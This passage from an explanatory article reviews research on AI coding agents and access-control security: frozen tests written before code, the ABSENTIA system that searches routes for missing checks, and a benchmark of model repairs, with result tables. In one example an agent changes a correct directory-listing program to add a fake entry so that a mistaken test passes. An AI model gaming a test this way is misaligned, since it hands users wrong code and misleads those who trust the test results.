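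If the database enforces the same rule as the handler, deleting the handler's check won't make a test fail. The team then has to switch off the database policy during the trial and test that policy in a separate trial. More importantly, the procedure can't reveal a check that nobody wrote, because there is nothing to delete. To find missing checks, the team has to go through the list of routes and work out which rule each one needs.

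### Writing and freezing the tests first

Tests that an agent writes after the code tend to accept the code's mistakes. The method in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* avoids this by fixing the tests before any code exists. It works in five steps:

1. A model describes how somebody might implement the task insecurely, and a search uses that description to find five relevant entries among 944 CWE weaknesses.
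2. A testing agent writes one functional test and one security test, which the system then freezes.
3. A coding agent writes the program with the same five entries but without seeing the tests.
4. The system runs the tests and passes any failures to the coding agent, which can attempt up to two repairs.
5. The system keeps a repair only if it fixes at least one of the two tests and breaks neither.

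The evaluation used 119 short tasks and separate hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote working and secure code in 81.2% of attempts with a plain prompt and 92.1% with the full method. Without the repairs, the rate was 89.4%, so most of the gain came before the frozen tests had any effect.

The method also did better than asking Claude Code to write secure code. On 48 of the tasks, a security-focused prompt raised Claude Code's joint rate only from 86.7% to 87.9%, because it lowered the share of working code from 94.2% to 88.8%. The full method reached 93.3% on both measures.

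Across five models, the system kept 291 repairs. According to the hidden tests, 71 of them turned a failing program into one that worked and was secure, and 11 made a working, secure program fail. In 66 of the 71 successes, the original program hadn't worked, so the frozen tests mainly helped fix functionality.

Freezing a test prevents an agent from changing it, but the test may still be wrong. In one task, the program had to list a directory's contents, and the generated test wrongly expected the directory's own name in the list. The agent changed its correct program to add a fake entry so that the test would pass. The same could happen if the earlier test, in which Bob downloads Alice's invoice, expected the wrong result. The tasks were also single functions whose dangers appear in a public catalogue, whereas the invoice service's team would have to derive the frozen tests from its own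 access table.

### Searching an application for missing checks

Existing applications may already contain access flaws, and most are too large to check often by hand. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to do this review. The system first maps the application's routes from its source code. An agent then examines each route and writes down what the route should guarantee. For an invoice download, the guarantee might be that only the account that owns the invoice receives it. The agent then finds the code that enforces the guarantee and tries to describe a request that would violate it.

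Duarte and colleagues tested the system on 30 published access control flaws in 25 open-source applications. They call this collection BAC-Bench, which is also the name of Liu and colleagues' separate collection of 46 flaws for testing repairs. These were the results on the 30 flaws:

| Method | Flaws found | Average reports per flaw tested |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, a static scanner | 0 | 213 |
| The same language model without direction | 3 | 6 |
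| Model examines every route | 18 | 119 |
| ABSENTIA, which also asks for a broken guarantee | 19 | 77 |

CodeQL, another scanner, also found none. The undirected model could take up to 200 turns but used 59 on average, and in 24 of 30 runs it treated the review as complete and stopped. Examining every route accounts for nearly all the improvement. Asking for a specific broken guarantee mainly reduced the number of reports.

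ABSENTIA missed 11 flaws. In three cases, the map didn't include the vulnerable route. In the other eight, the agent read the route but didn't report the flaw. Two of the 19 successes are doubtful because the system still reported the flaw after the developers had fixed it.

Claude Opus 4.8 checked a sample of the reports against the code and confirmed 51%. A human reviewer who hadn't seen the model's verdicts confirmed 42% of a smaller sample, so 51% may be too high. Some of the confirmed reports describe unpublished flaws, so the share of useful reports can't be calculated from the 30 known flaws alone.

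A system that infers the rules from the code has to guess when the code is ambiguous. As Duarte and colleagues point out, an invoice handler without an ownership check would be correct in an application where users share invoices.

### Repairing access flaws

Liu and colleagues tested whether models could repair a security flaw that somebody had already found. They gave models a description of each of the 46 flaws in their study and the steps an attacker would take, then ran the repaired application. A repair counted as successful if it stopped the attack and still let legitimate users do their work.

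| Setting | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| Eight models, one response each | 37.68% |
| With error messages if the patch doesn't apply | 51.18% |
| With those messages and access to the project's files | 66.03% |
| Codex | 76.81% |
| Claude Code | 78.99% |

The first figure is a poor measure of how well the models understand access control, because 37.5% of the patches in the single-response setting failed before any security test. Their format was wrong or they didn't match the files. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 30.43% in that setting and 75.36% with both kinds of help.

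Access to more files helped because a security rule often depends on code in other files. In one case, a model that was given only the files from the official fix wrote code to check whether an account was marked "disabled". The check had no effect because the application, XWiki, marked accounts as "active" instead.

Of the 810 patches that applied and compiled but failed a test, 588 passed the functional tests but left the attack possible. Another 169 stopped the attack but blocked legitimate users, and the remaining 53 left the attack possible and also blocked legitimate users. The most common problem was a wrong or incomplete access policy, rather than a misplaced check.

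This study also provides a rare comparison with human developers. The official patches for five of the 46 flaws failed at least one of the same tests. That failure rate is much lower than any model's, although the developers had the advantage of knowing their own projects.

### The cost of false alarms and unclear policies

ABSENTIA's searches had a modest median computing cost of $44 per application, ranging from $2 to $316. The reviewer's time costs more. If each of 77 reports takes ten minutes to check, the review takes almost 13 hours, and more than half of that time may be spent on false alarms. Later searches can reuse earlier results for unchanged code, but this let them skip a median of only 37% of the routes, and none in 8 of the 30 cases.

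Sending the reports straight to a repair agent would save that time but could lock out legitimate users. When a report wrongly flags someone's access as unauthorized, the obvious repair is to remove that access, and the functional tests may not cover that user. Farinha's strict backends show that supplying requirements in advance can cause similar losses.

A person who knows the business has to settle such cases, preferably before the agent starts. For the invoice service, that means filling in the 20 cells of the access table, which then supplies the text of the request, the database policies and the expected test results. An agent could draft the table from existing code, but somebody at the company would have to correct any mistakes it copied from that code.
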